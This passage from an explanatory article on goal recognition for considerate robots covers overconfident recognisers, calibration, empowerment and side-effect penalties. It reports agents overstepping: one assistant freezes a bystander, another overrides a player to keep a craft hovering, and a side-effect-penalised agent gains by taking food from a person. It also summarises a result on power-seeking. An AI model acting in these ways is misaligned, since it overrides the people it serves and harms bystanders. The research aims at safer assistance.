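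A test that counted correct guesses would score this recogniser the same as one that knew the true shares, but the robot would act differently on the two beliefs. With a caring coefficient of 25, it takes the cart to the far bay if L and R each have a probability of at least 0.12. It therefore goes to the bay if it uses the true shares, but closes R if it uses the planner's numbers. In either case, the robot keeps open whichever option it thinks most likely, so its excess confidence harms people who are going somewhere else.

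### Where the extra confidence comes from

The simplest source is a rationality parameter that is too high. Two steps left have a cost difference of 0 for L and 4 for R, so with equal priors the planner method gives

$$\frac{P(L \mid O)}{P(R \mid O)} = \frac{1+e^{4\beta}}{2}$$

| $\beta$ | Odds of L over R | Probability of R | Caring coefficient needed before the robot uses the bay |
|---|---|---|---|
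| 0.25 | 1.9 | 0.26 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.16 | 19 |
| 1 | 28 | 0.034 | 89 |
| 2 | 1,490 | 0.0007 | 4,480 |
| True shares | 1.3 | 0.30 | 10 |

The odds grow exponentially with $\beta$, so raising it from 1 to 2 multiplies them by more than 50. Designers have little evidence to help them choose a value. In Baker and colleagues' three experiments, the values that best fitted people's judgements ranged from 0.5 to 5.

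The step-by-step method makes the robot even more sure, because it counts every step as fresh evidence. With a $\beta$ of 1, each step left is 7.4 times as likely for someone going to L as for someone going to R, so two steps give odds of 55. But someone who takes two steps to a noticeboard has made only one decision. Given the habits above, the first step left makes L 2.7 times as likely as R, since a third of the shortest routes to L begin that way. The second step should lower the odds to 1.3, because every notice reader takes it and few people bound for L do, but the method multiplies them by 7.4 again.

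Another source of overconfidence is Ramírez and Geffner's approximation, which counts only the best plan of each kind, so one of four equally good plans gets a likelihood of one half. The error is larger after two steps left. Only 1 of the 15 shortest routes to L begins that way, yet the formula still gives L a likelihood of one half. If we replace that half with 1/15 and leave the numbers for M and R alone, the odds of L over R fall from 28 to 3.7, and R's probability rises to 0.18. The approximation can also make a recogniser too hesitant. After three steps up, it gives L a probability of 0.27, while counting routes gives 0.14.

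The formula also treats the planner's costs as exact. Suppose the person takes one step up, and a planner with too little time to search misses the direct route to R and returns a cost of 8 instead of 6. R's probability drops from 0.27 to 0.08. A robot with a coefficient of 25 would go to the bay if the cost were correct, but because of the error it closes R.

In the word-spelling tests of 2010, the fast planner saw a tenth of the actions, cut 20 possible words to fewer than two on average, and never kept the true one. Even when it saw every action, it still missed the true word in 27% of the problems. These errors don't cancel out across goals, because the goal ranked highest is often one that the errors happened to favour.

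An agent that keeps too many possible goals probably does less harm to bystanders than one that becomes too sure. Meneguzzi and colleagues prove that their linear program never overestimates the cost of a plan that contains the observed actions. When the estimate is far too low, wrong goals seem less costly than they are, so the recogniser tends to keep too many of them. Tightening the estimates raised them more for the wrong goals than for the right ones.

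### Why caring more doesn't repair it

Making the robot care more may not make up for a bad recogniser. With a caring coefficient of 100, the robot closes a door only if it gives that door a probability below 0.03. After seeing two steps left, a robot with a $\beta$ of 1 gives R a probability of 0.034, just enough to leave it open. A robot with a $\beta$ of 2 gives R 0.0007 and closes it, expecting a total cost of 1.07.

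With the true shares, closing R has an expected cost of 1 + 100 × 0.3 = 31, while using the bay has a cost of 4. Out of every 100 people who take those two steps, 30 find their door closed, and the robot saves 300 steps in total. Raising the coefficient has made the mistake worse by the robot's own standard, since at a coefficient of 10 the two options had the same true expected cost.

The robot multiplies the coefficient by the probability, so if the probability is about 450 times too small, the coefficient has to be about 450 times larger to compensate. But a coefficient that large would send the robot to the bay for nearly every other passer-by, including those whose goal it has judged correctly.

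Overconfidence also makes an agent less likely to resolve ambiguity by asking or waiting. A robot that puts the risk of closing the person's door at 0.0007 will ask where they are going only if being stopped is less than a thousandth as bad for them as finding the door closed. It also sees no reason to wait a step to learn more, because the delay adds a penalty of 1 and the robot expects to save at most 0.07.

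### How to measure calibration

A recogniser is calibrated if the goals it gives a probability of 0.3 turn out to be true 30% of the time. To check this, a researcher groups many predictions by their stated probability and compares that probability with how often the predictions in each group came true. This requires records of where people went. Calibration isn't enough, because if the three doors are equally popular, a robot that always gives each door a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing from watching people.

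The Brier score rewards a recogniser for being both calibrated and informative. It adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened:

$$B = \sum_g \left(P(g \mid O) - \mathbb{1}[g \text{ is the true goal}]\right)^2$$

The score is 0 for a confident correct prediction and 2 for a confident wrong one. For people who take two steps left, predicting the true shares would score 0.66 on average, and predicting equal thirds would score 0.67. The planner method would score 1.09 with a $\beta$ of 1 and 1.20 with a $\beta$ of 2, so a robot would do better to ignore those two steps than to use the planner method at either setting.

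Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, add two measures of how badly a recogniser fails. The first is the average probability it assigns to the true goal in the worst 10% of moments. The second is how often it assigns a probability of 0.92 or more to a wrong goal, as the planner method does when someone heading for R walks to the noticeboard.

Anschel and Keren tested recognisers on drone recordings of vehicles at roundabouts and pedestrians at intersections. All the vehicles follow the same arc until they leave the roundabout, so a good recogniser has to treat several exits as possible for most of the way. One recogniser was a neural network trained to name the exit from the path so far. Anschel and Keren's program instead learns what paths to a given destination look like. For each candidate exit, it generates paths that fit the movements observed so far, then uses Bayes' rule to give more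 probability to the exits whose paths fit best. They always tested the programs at a location that wasn't used in training.

| | True exit ranked first | Brier score | Probability of the true exit, worst 10% | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, trained classifier | 63.4% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 48.4% |
| Vehicles, WoRD | 71.3% | 0.22 | 0.34 | 14.1% |
| Pedestrians, trained classifier | 57.1% | 0.39 | 0.04 | 51.2% |
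| Pedestrians, WoRD | 65.7% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 17.0% |

The last column can't be a share of all moments, although the paper defines it that way, because the classifier ranked a wrong exit first for pedestrians at only 43% of moments and so can't have been confidently wrong at 51%. The column may instead be a share of the wrong guesses, so it is safer to use it only to compare the two programs.

The column for the worst moments matters most for a considerate robot. There, the classifier gave the true exit a probability of 0.04 or 0.05, low enough for a robot with a coefficient of 25 to block that exit. WoRD's averages were well above that robot's threshold of 0.12.

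On an easy simulated course with three goals, the classifier ranked the true goal first more often than WoRD (88% of the time against 85%), but its confident-and-wrong rate was still five times as high, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed. Anschel and Keren attribute this to training, which pushes such classifiers to put all the probability on the recorded goal even when the path fits several. Because that training also penalises confident mistakes, the unfamiliar locations probably added to the problem in the traffic tests.

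They also changed the list of candidate destinations without retraining WoRD. When they added six irrelevant destinations to a course with two goals, its accuracy fell by 18 points and the probability it gave its top choice fell by 31, so it became less sure as it became less accurate. When they removed the true destination from the list, WoRD became more uncertain, whereas an older recogniser became confident in a wrong goal.

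### Letting surprises lower the confidence

A robot can estimate $\beta$ while it watches a person instead of fixing it beforehand. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) proposed this for robots that move among people in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. They took $\beta$ to measure how well the robot's model currently explains the person's behavior, rather than how rational the person is. Two years later, Bobu and colleagues used a similar estimate on their robot arm.

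Their robot keeps about ten possible values of $\beta$, each with a probability, and updates them after every movement. It can update the person's possible goals at the same time. If no goal explains the movements well, low values of $\beta$ become more probable and the robot predicts a wider range of future positions. Older movements gradually count for less, so the robot can regain confidence.

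Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that had to cross the same space. They compared a drone that estimated $\beta$ with drones that fixed it at 0.05 or 10:

- When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew, all three did about equally well.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the drone that estimated $\beta$ kept farther away from them than the others did and still arrived sooner.
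- When people walked to a goal missing from the drone's list, all three kept similar distances, but the drone that estimated $\beta$ was several seconds faster.

The people in the recordings couldn't react to the drone. The tests also measured how close it came to them, not whether it got in the way of what they wanted to do.

The corridor shows what the method can do for a door. Suppose the robot thinks $\beta$ may be 0.25, 1 or 2, with equal probability at first. It uses the step-by-step method and watches someone bound for R walk to the noticeboard and back. (The fading of older steps is left out here.)

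| What the person has done | Probability that $\beta$ is 0.25, 1, 2 | R, $\beta$ estimated | R, $\beta$ fixed at 1 | R, $\beta$ fixed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps left | 0.28, 0.33, 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Then one step back | 0.62, 0.32, 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.009 |
| Then another step back | 0.79, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The robot's confidence in its model rises during the detour, because somebody walking efficiently to L could take the same two steps. It falls only when the person turns round. With a coefficient of 25, all three robots would close R after the second step left. The one that estimates $\beta$ would choose the bay after the person's first step back, and the other two would choose it one step later.

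Considering several values of $\beta$ helps more than the updating does. After two steps to the left, the chance that $\beta$ is low keeps the probability of R at 0.06, so with a coefficient of 100 the robot would already go to the bay, whereas both robots with a fixed $\beta$ would close R.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) extended the idea to neural networks that predict how drivers will steer and accelerate. When a driver does something to which the network assigned a low probability, the robot car widens the range of movements it prepares for. In one example, an oncoming driver makes an unpredicted U-turn, and the robot car detects the possible collision two seconds earlier than it would have otherwise. At every step, the car also mixes a little of its initial, even belief about the network's reliability back into its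 current belief, so it never becomes certain that the network is right, however long the driver behaves predictably.

Wider predictions suit a car, which can brake and avoid everywhere the other driver might go, but the cart robot has to leave the cart somewhere. When it loses all confidence in its model, it falls back on its prior, and if its records show that this person rarely uses R, it may close R anyway.

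### Temperatures, floors and ensembles

Designers can also correct the recogniser's probabilities afterwards. Tempering raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature $T$ above 1 makes them more even. With a $\beta$ of 1, the planner method needs a temperature of about 12 to bring R up to its true share after two steps left.

If the person turns up at the noticeboard and walks until they are one step from L, the planner method still gives L a probability of 0.93, because the cost differences haven't changed. A temperature of 12 would lower that to 0.40, even though the person has almost reached L. A single temperature can correct a recogniser's average overconfidence, but it can't lower confidence only at the moments when it is too high.

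A probability floor keeps each goal's probability from falling too low. The imaginary occasions that Gusmão and colleagues added in 2021 give each goal's prior such a floor, but the floor gets lower as records accumulate. After 100 recorded walks, none of them to R, the prior for R is 1/103, which would be too low for even a robot with a coefficient of 100 to keep R open on the prior alone.

The designers could put the floor on the final probabilities instead. With a coefficient of 100, the robot uses the bay if L and R both have at least 0.03. A floor of 0.02 never changes that choice. A floor of 0.03 sends the robot to the bay every time, even when the person is already opening L. In the corridor, then, this floor either makes no difference or overrides all the evidence. It is more useful with the worst-case rule, where it keeps the robot from ruling out a door that somebody could still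 want.

An ensemble averages the answers of several recognisers. With $\beta$ at 0.25, 1 and 2, the planner method gives R probabilities of 0.26, 0.034 and 0.0007, which average 0.10. Nearly all of that average comes from the recogniser with $\beta$ at 0.25, the least certain of the three. In an average of three, R's probability can't fall below a third of the highest that any member gives it, so one uncertain recogniser can keep a door open if the coefficient is high enough.

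Agreement among an ensemble's members is useful evidence only if they make different mistakes. With a $\beta$ of 1, the planner and step-by-step methods give R probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, but both treat detours as random noise, so their agreement is no evidence that R is unlikely.

### Are language models better calibrated?

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested the probabilities that four language models assign to possible goals. For each planning problem, the models received a description, a list of possible goals (14.5 on average) and some of the actions. Each model had to assign every goal a probability, name the most likely goal or goals and then explain its answer. The table shows how often the goals each recogniser named included the true one, followed by how many goals it named on average, with the landmark method for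 comparison.

| Actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45%, 1.3 | 67%, 4.9 | 47%, 4.6 |
| 30% | 59%, 1.2 | 69%, 3.5 | 37%, 2.0 |
| 50% | 69%, 1.1 | 77%, 2.7 | 45%, 1.7 |
| 100% | 99%, 1.2 | 97%, 1.3 | 79%, 1.3 |

As GPT-5.4 saw more of the actions, it narrowed its answer from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and left out the true goal more often. A robot that protected only the goals it named would have done better with less evidence. GPT-OSS, a smaller model with openly available weights, narrowed its answer more slowly and kept the true goal more often. GPT-4o was about as accurate with all the actions (45%) as with a tenth of them (44%), and less accurate in between. Qwen 3.5 often returned no usable answer.

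Gusmão, Oren and their co-authors read the models' explanations and conclude that all four models were overconfident when they had seen few actions. They don't report a Brier score or any other calibration measure, although they could have computed one from the probabilities each model had to give for each goal. The models stated these probabilities before giving an explanation, and the researchers leave open whether reasoning first would help.

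There is some evidence that reasoning and running code help models update their beliefs correctly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models' beliefs with exact Bayesian answers as evidence came in, for instance while the models classified invented proteins from a series of measurements. It measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in the direction that most heavily penalises dropping a hypothesis that is still possible. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered directly. They did far better when they could reason and run code, and reasoning models matched the exact answers where a formula existed.

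In those protein tests, however, a known model determines how likely each measurement is. Nobody can give the cart robot a comparable model of how people walk to a noticeboard. The planner method's arithmetic was also exact, and it still gave R a probability of 0.03. A language model that applies Bayes' rule perfectly to the wrong likelihoods will be just as overconfident.

In more general tests, the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The gap was larger on hard questions, and on the easiest ones the models were not confident enough. Guessing a goal from one or two steps is hard, so the gap is likely to be larger when a robot has to act early.

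*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in agents that decide when to ask their user a question. For all three methods it compares, stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate. It concludes that the scores are useful for ranking but can't serve as probabilities without recalibration against results. The cart robot could use a ranking to choose between closing L and closing R, but it needs probabilities to decide whether the trip to the bay is worth making.

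## Does guessing goals beat keeping every option open?

The cart robot could also stop guessing and always take its cart to the far bay. Each trip would then have a cost of 4 instead of 1, but the robot would never close anybody's door. With a caring coefficient of 10, guessing is better if the robot closes the door the person wants on fewer than 30% of trips. That isn't hard when the three doors are equally popular, because even a robot that always parked against L without looking would close the wanted door on only 33% of trips. With a coefficient of 100, the limit is 3%, which is hard to meet for a recogniser that has seen one or two steps.

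Several research groups have built agents that protect or expand people's options without inferring their goals. Most of the experiments test whether an agent helps the person it works for. Only a few test whether it avoids hindering people it doesn't work for, which is the problem a considerate agent faces.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, deal with not hindering. They argue that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. Their agent therefore gets an extra reward for how easily it could carry out a future task from its present state $s$:

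$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \kappa\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach one particular state, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps in the shortest route there from $s$. The discount $\gamma$ is just below 1, so a nearby state counts for almost 1 and an unreachable one for 0. $D(s)$ is 1 when the agent has finished its current task and $1-\gamma$ before that. $F$ gives every possible state the same probability, so the agent never has to watch anyone. The weight $\kappa$ is the highest that still lets the agent complete its own task.

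This reward gives the agent a reason to stop people from using things up. In one test grid, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. Once the person has eaten it, no future task can involve the sushi, so the agent earns more by taking it off the belt. Similarly, a kitchen robot with this reward would have a reason to take the last of the milk from a student about to drink it.

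To remedy this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's state with a baseline, the state that would have resulted from doing nothing for the same number of steps. If every action has a fixed effect, each task counts for the lower of its values in the two states. The sushi is gone in the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. They prove that, under the same condition, no behaviour earns more extra reward than doing nothing.

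The baseline, meaning what would happen if the agent did nothing, has to start at the beginning of the task. Suppose the agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the agent recalculates the baseline at every step, then once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, and the agent isn't penalized for leaving the door open. The agent has a reason to close the door if the baseline starts when it was still indoors with the door shut.

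The table gives the average number of interferences (sushi) or side effects (the other columns) per run. The vase stands on the shortest path. The agent has to move the box, which gets stuck permanently if pushed into a corner. In the last grid, two boxes block coins that the agent has to collect.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
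| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the start loses that reward once its task makes it do something irreversible, so it has no reason to be careful afterwards. The future-task agent still has a reason to be careful, because its reward depends on being able to do other tasks. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An approximation with a neural network left 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

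The agent itself would carry out all of these future tasks. In the corridor, the robot can push its cart away from L in one more step, which lowers the value of going through L by 1% when $\gamma$ is 0.99. A person who can't move the cart can't use the door at all. Alamdari and colleagues tested a version of this method on their doll problem, and the agent left the doll at the agent's own entrance, where it could easily get the doll if it came back. Assuming that the agent would do the future tasks also left the allergic cook without a meal.

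Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a related method, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its own ability to pursue a set of other goals. The agent behaves cautiously and still does its job even when those goals are randomly generated and unrelated to what the designers want. Turner also proves that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power by keeping the agent's own options open. A robot that takes the only key to a room keeps its own options open but limits everyone else's, so a considerate agent needs a measure of what other people can do.

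*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) gets such a measure by having the agent imagine swapping places with others. A robot shares a grid with a cat, and each can hurt the other. The robot values a state partly by the reward it would expect in the cat's place. The more weight it gave to the cat, the fewer cats it hurt, and it eventually learned to survive without hurting them, though more slowly. This example concerns not hindering others, and the method works here because the robot and the cat are both worse off when hurt. Bussmann and colleagues note that many other rewards are specific to one agent or one task, as a preference for door L would be.

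### Giving the person more control

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, study helping. Their agent tries to raise a person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions can affect what happens:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec A)} I(\vec A;\, S_T \mid s)$$

Here $\vec A$ is a sequence of $T$ actions and $S_T$ is the state they lead to. $I$ is mutual information, which is high if knowing the person's actions greatly reduces an observer's uncertainty about the final state. When every action has a fixed effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach in $T$ steps.

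Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to go through C. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal may guess B and open the wrong door. A robot that increases the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It has no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

One experiment compared the two approaches directly. A simulated person stands in a grid, surrounded by blocks too heavy for them to move, and a helper moves the blocks without being told which space the person wants to reach. One helper keeps a probability for each goal on a list and updates it as the person moves. The other moves blocks to increase the person's empowerment. Each result covers 100 trials with randomly chosen goals, and the average number of steps excludes failed trials.

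| Helper | Person in a corner: reached goal, steps | Person in the centre: reached goal, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 | 100%, 1.91 |
| Infers it, two goals listed, true goal included | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Infers it, two goals listed, true goal missing | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.30 |
| Infers it, every space listed | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.80 |

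Inference was quicker when the helper had a short list of possible goals that included the true one, and much less reliable otherwise. A helper that listed every space, which guarantees that the true goal is included, did slightly worse than one whose short list left it out. In the failed trials, the helper put a block on the person's true goal. The person then waited next to the block, so the helper got no new evidence and never corrected itself. The experiment was about helping, but the harm is the same as when the cart robot parks against the wrong door.

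Which method is better depends on how bad a failure is. In the centre of the grid, if a failed trial counts as 10 steps, inference with two listed goals does better on average when the true goal is on the list more than about 40% of the time. If a failure counts as 100 steps, the true goal has to be on the list about 95% of the time.

Du and colleagues also tested an assistant with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. The assistant could change the player's inputs but couldn't see the site, so an assistant rewarded only for successful landings had to work out from those inputs where the player was heading. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with that assistant, and 33% of the time when it also got a small reward for keeping the craft controllable. The second version combined guessing goals with keeping options open, since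 it was still learning to land where the player wanted.

The weight on control had to stay small. When it was too high, the assistant overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, because a landed craft can no longer go anywhere. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which develops a similar method for helping one person, identifies this as the main risk, since empowerment may conflict with what someone wants when pursuing one goal means giving up others. Drinking the last of the milk is one such goal. Its method was tested only on simulated people.

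### What happens to the bystander

None of those experiments includes a person whom the helper doesn't serve. Yang and colleagues, whose grids contain a user and a bystander, trained one assistant to infer the user's goal and another to raise the user's empowerment. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence under each, which makes this a test of hindering:

| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
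|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be chance. In the last two, the assistant that inferred a goal did far more damage. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise interfering with the inferred goal, and froze the bystander to remove the noise. The empowerment assistant calculated the user's prospects assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

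Its other habits did more harm. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, an assistant gathered boxes into a narrow gap and stayed there until the user came that way. When the bystander started in a corner behind a box, assistants left the box in place because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.

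These results don't show that guessing goals is worse for bystanders in general, because the assistant guessed only the user's goal and neither assistant's objective included the bystander. Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weights. The empowerment assistant had reduced the bystander's influence in 106 of the 110 layouts they tried. In those 106, the new objective raised it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. The conflict was probably unusually common in the layouts they tried.

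### What counts as an option

A robot that treats all future states as equally likely goals is still guessing what people's goals are. Suppose a person can stand on 25 cells of the corridor floor, one cell in the stationery cupboard behind L, 10 in the office behind M and 40 in the office behind R. If all 76 cells are equally likely goals, L has a probability of 1/76 and R has 40/76. At a caring coefficient of 10, parking against L has an expected cost of 1.13, so the robot blocks the cupboard every day, however many people come for paper. If the robot treats the three doors as equally likely instead, each has a probability of 1/3 and the robot goes to the bay.

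Empowerment has the same difficulty. If the person has time to reach every cell, closing L lowers their empowerment by 0.02 bits and closing R lowers it by 1.08 bits. The result also depends on the time limit. Yang and colleagues measured influence over the next three steps, and every door is at least four moves from where the person starts. By that measure, closing any door would not lower the person's empowerment until they had walked closer.

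Alamdari and colleagues point out that the measure can also count things nobody wants to control. In Du and colleagues' grid, the helper counted the places where the blocks could end up as well as the places where the person could. A measure based only on the total number of reachable states can also miss a loss. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that swaps the sushi on the belt for a vase. The vase breaks and the sushi survives, but the person may have the same number of reachable states as before.

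When several people are affected, someone also has to decide how to combine their options. Suppose one person can reach 2 rooms and another can reach 40, and the robot can open one more room for either. If the robot counts rooms, the two choices are equally good. If it adds up empowerment, which is logarithmic here, it helps the first person, who gains 0.58 bits, rather than the second, who gains 0.04. Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weights, and admit that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. They also note that the assistant would need to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes unrealistic as the number of bystanders grows.

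*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) tries to answer some of these objections. It criticises the usual measure for ignoring people's mistakes, whether they can attain their goals, and how to combine several people's empowerment. Its objective covers the goals people might have, because their actual goals change and observation can't fully identify them. The agent still needs a model of how people behave given each goal, which is the same model a recogniser uses for its likelihoods. Such an agent can't become too sure that someone is going to L, but it can be wrong about whether a person who wanted R would manage to get there.

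Keeping every option open also takes effort. A robot that always uses the far bay takes 3 extra steps even when a person has already turned left and is plainly not going to R. With a uniform distribution over a long list of doors, the robot skips the detour, because each door's probability is too small to justify it. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by raising the weight $\kappa$ as far as the agent's own task allows, so their agent makes detours for goals that may matter to nobody.

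### How well do current assistants guess?

The strongest reason to keep guessing goals would be that recognisers have become good at it. Two 2026 benchmarks, both about helping, test how well language-model assistants infer what people want or believe without being told.

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) puts a robot in simulated homes with people who may need help. In one scene, David goes to fetch an apple that is no longer where he thinks it is. The robot should do nothing until his mistake stops him from finding it, then take the apple out of the refrigerator and give it to him. The table shows how often each system stepped in at the right time when somebody needed help, how often it stayed out when nobody did, and how often it completed the task.

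| System | Stepped in when needed | Stayed out when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0% |
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |

The high scores in the middle column mostly come from models that hardly ever did anything. OneThinker, which isn't in the results table, stayed silent in every episode and so scored 100% in that column. MindClaw, Zhang and colleagues' system, keeps a table of where each object is and a separate record of where each person thinks it is. Without the object table, it completed no tasks. Newer models may do better, but MindClaw with all its additions still missed the right moment nearly two times out of three.

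A silent assistant is useless as a helper but does bystanders little harm. The cart robot can't choose to do nothing, because its own task requires it to put the cart somewhere.

In *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the person does make a request, but it rests on a mistake. For example, a programmer sees an error about a missing package and asks the assistant to reinstall it, but the package is already installed and the program is running in the wrong environment. *BASIS* has 390 such cases about software, education, culture and personal preferences. Another language model scored the answers out of 100, and its scores agreed closely with human experts' scores on a sample. The table shows the scores for the proposed solution, averaged over the four subjects.

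| Model | Asked only to help | Told to infer the user's beliefs first | Same, after ten turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |

Telling the models to think about the user's beliefs helped, but showing them ten turns of conversation helped more. The cart robot has no conversation with a bystander in a corridor, so its situation is closer to the middle column than to the last one.

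Ruan and colleagues then gave models information about the user's beliefs and background instead of making them infer it. Correct information generally improved the solutions, but for every model they tested, information taken at random from other cases made the solutions worse on average than no information. Similarly, most plans in the HINT-Plan household trials failed when the guess about the person's goal was wrong.

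An assistant may not act on a good guess. Ruan and colleagues also examined records of real programmers working with coding agents and judged about 47% of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect. The agents noticed the problem and changed what they did in only 19.1% of those cases.

### When each policy does better

An agent with the right probabilities for a person's possible goals can't do worse on average by using them, because it can still keep every option open whenever that is best. Not guessing can therefore be better only if the probabilities are wrong or take too much effort to get.

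The corridor example shows how much it matters when the probabilities are wrong. Suppose again that the doors are equally popular, that one in six people reads the noticeboard first, and that the rest pick a shortest route at random. The robot has other work to do while it watches a person take two steps, and then it decides where to park. The table gives its average total cost, including the coefficient for every closed door. The two middle columns use the planner method.

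| Caring coefficient | Always the far bay | Guess, $\beta$ = 1 | Guess, $\beta$ = 2 | Guess with the true shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 25 | 4 | 4.78 | 3.89 | 3.06 |
| 100 | 4 | 4.00 | 8.94 | 3.06 |

With a coefficient of 10, every robot that guesses beats the bay, although one person in six finds their door closed. With higher coefficients, the planner method does worse than the bay, matches it or beats it only slightly, while using the true shares always beats it. The planner method's losses come from people who walk to the noticeboard on their way to R. With a coefficient of 100 and a $\beta$ of 1, the robot is just unsure enough to use the bay every time, so it gains nothing from watching. Keeping every option open is the safer policy when losing one would be very bad for somebody and nobody has checked the recogniser's probabilities against what people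 did.

Keeping every option open is also the better policy when it takes little effort. If the bay had a cost of 1.5 instead of 4, a robot with a coefficient of 10 would use the bay unless it gave the less likely of L and R a probability below 0.05, and even a good recogniser would seldom be worth building. Closing the fridge and putting the salt on a low shelf also take little effort.

Guessing goals does better when the agent can't keep every option open. The kitchen robot has to use either the pot or the last of the milk. If it chooses at random, it spoils half the students' plans. If it knows only that 70% of students come for pasta, it always spares the pot and spoils the plans of the 30% who came for tea. If it also watches whether the student fills the kettle, it spoils 17% of plans. An agent that protects a broad set of goals has no advantage here, because it still has to decide which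 goal to give up.

A helper can also combine the two approaches. Du and colleagues point out that their goal-inferring helper could have escaped every deadlock by switching to empowerment. In each case the person was standing next to the block that covered their goal, and moving it would have given them more options. The cart robot could similarly stay within reach and move the cart whenever a person stops in front of it. This rule doesn't require a list of goals, so it would also work for someone going to a door the designers forgot to include.

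Watching helps only if it causes the robot little delay. If the robot must stand idle during the person's first two steps, every number in the table outside the first column rises by 2, and the far bay is the best choice at all three coefficients.
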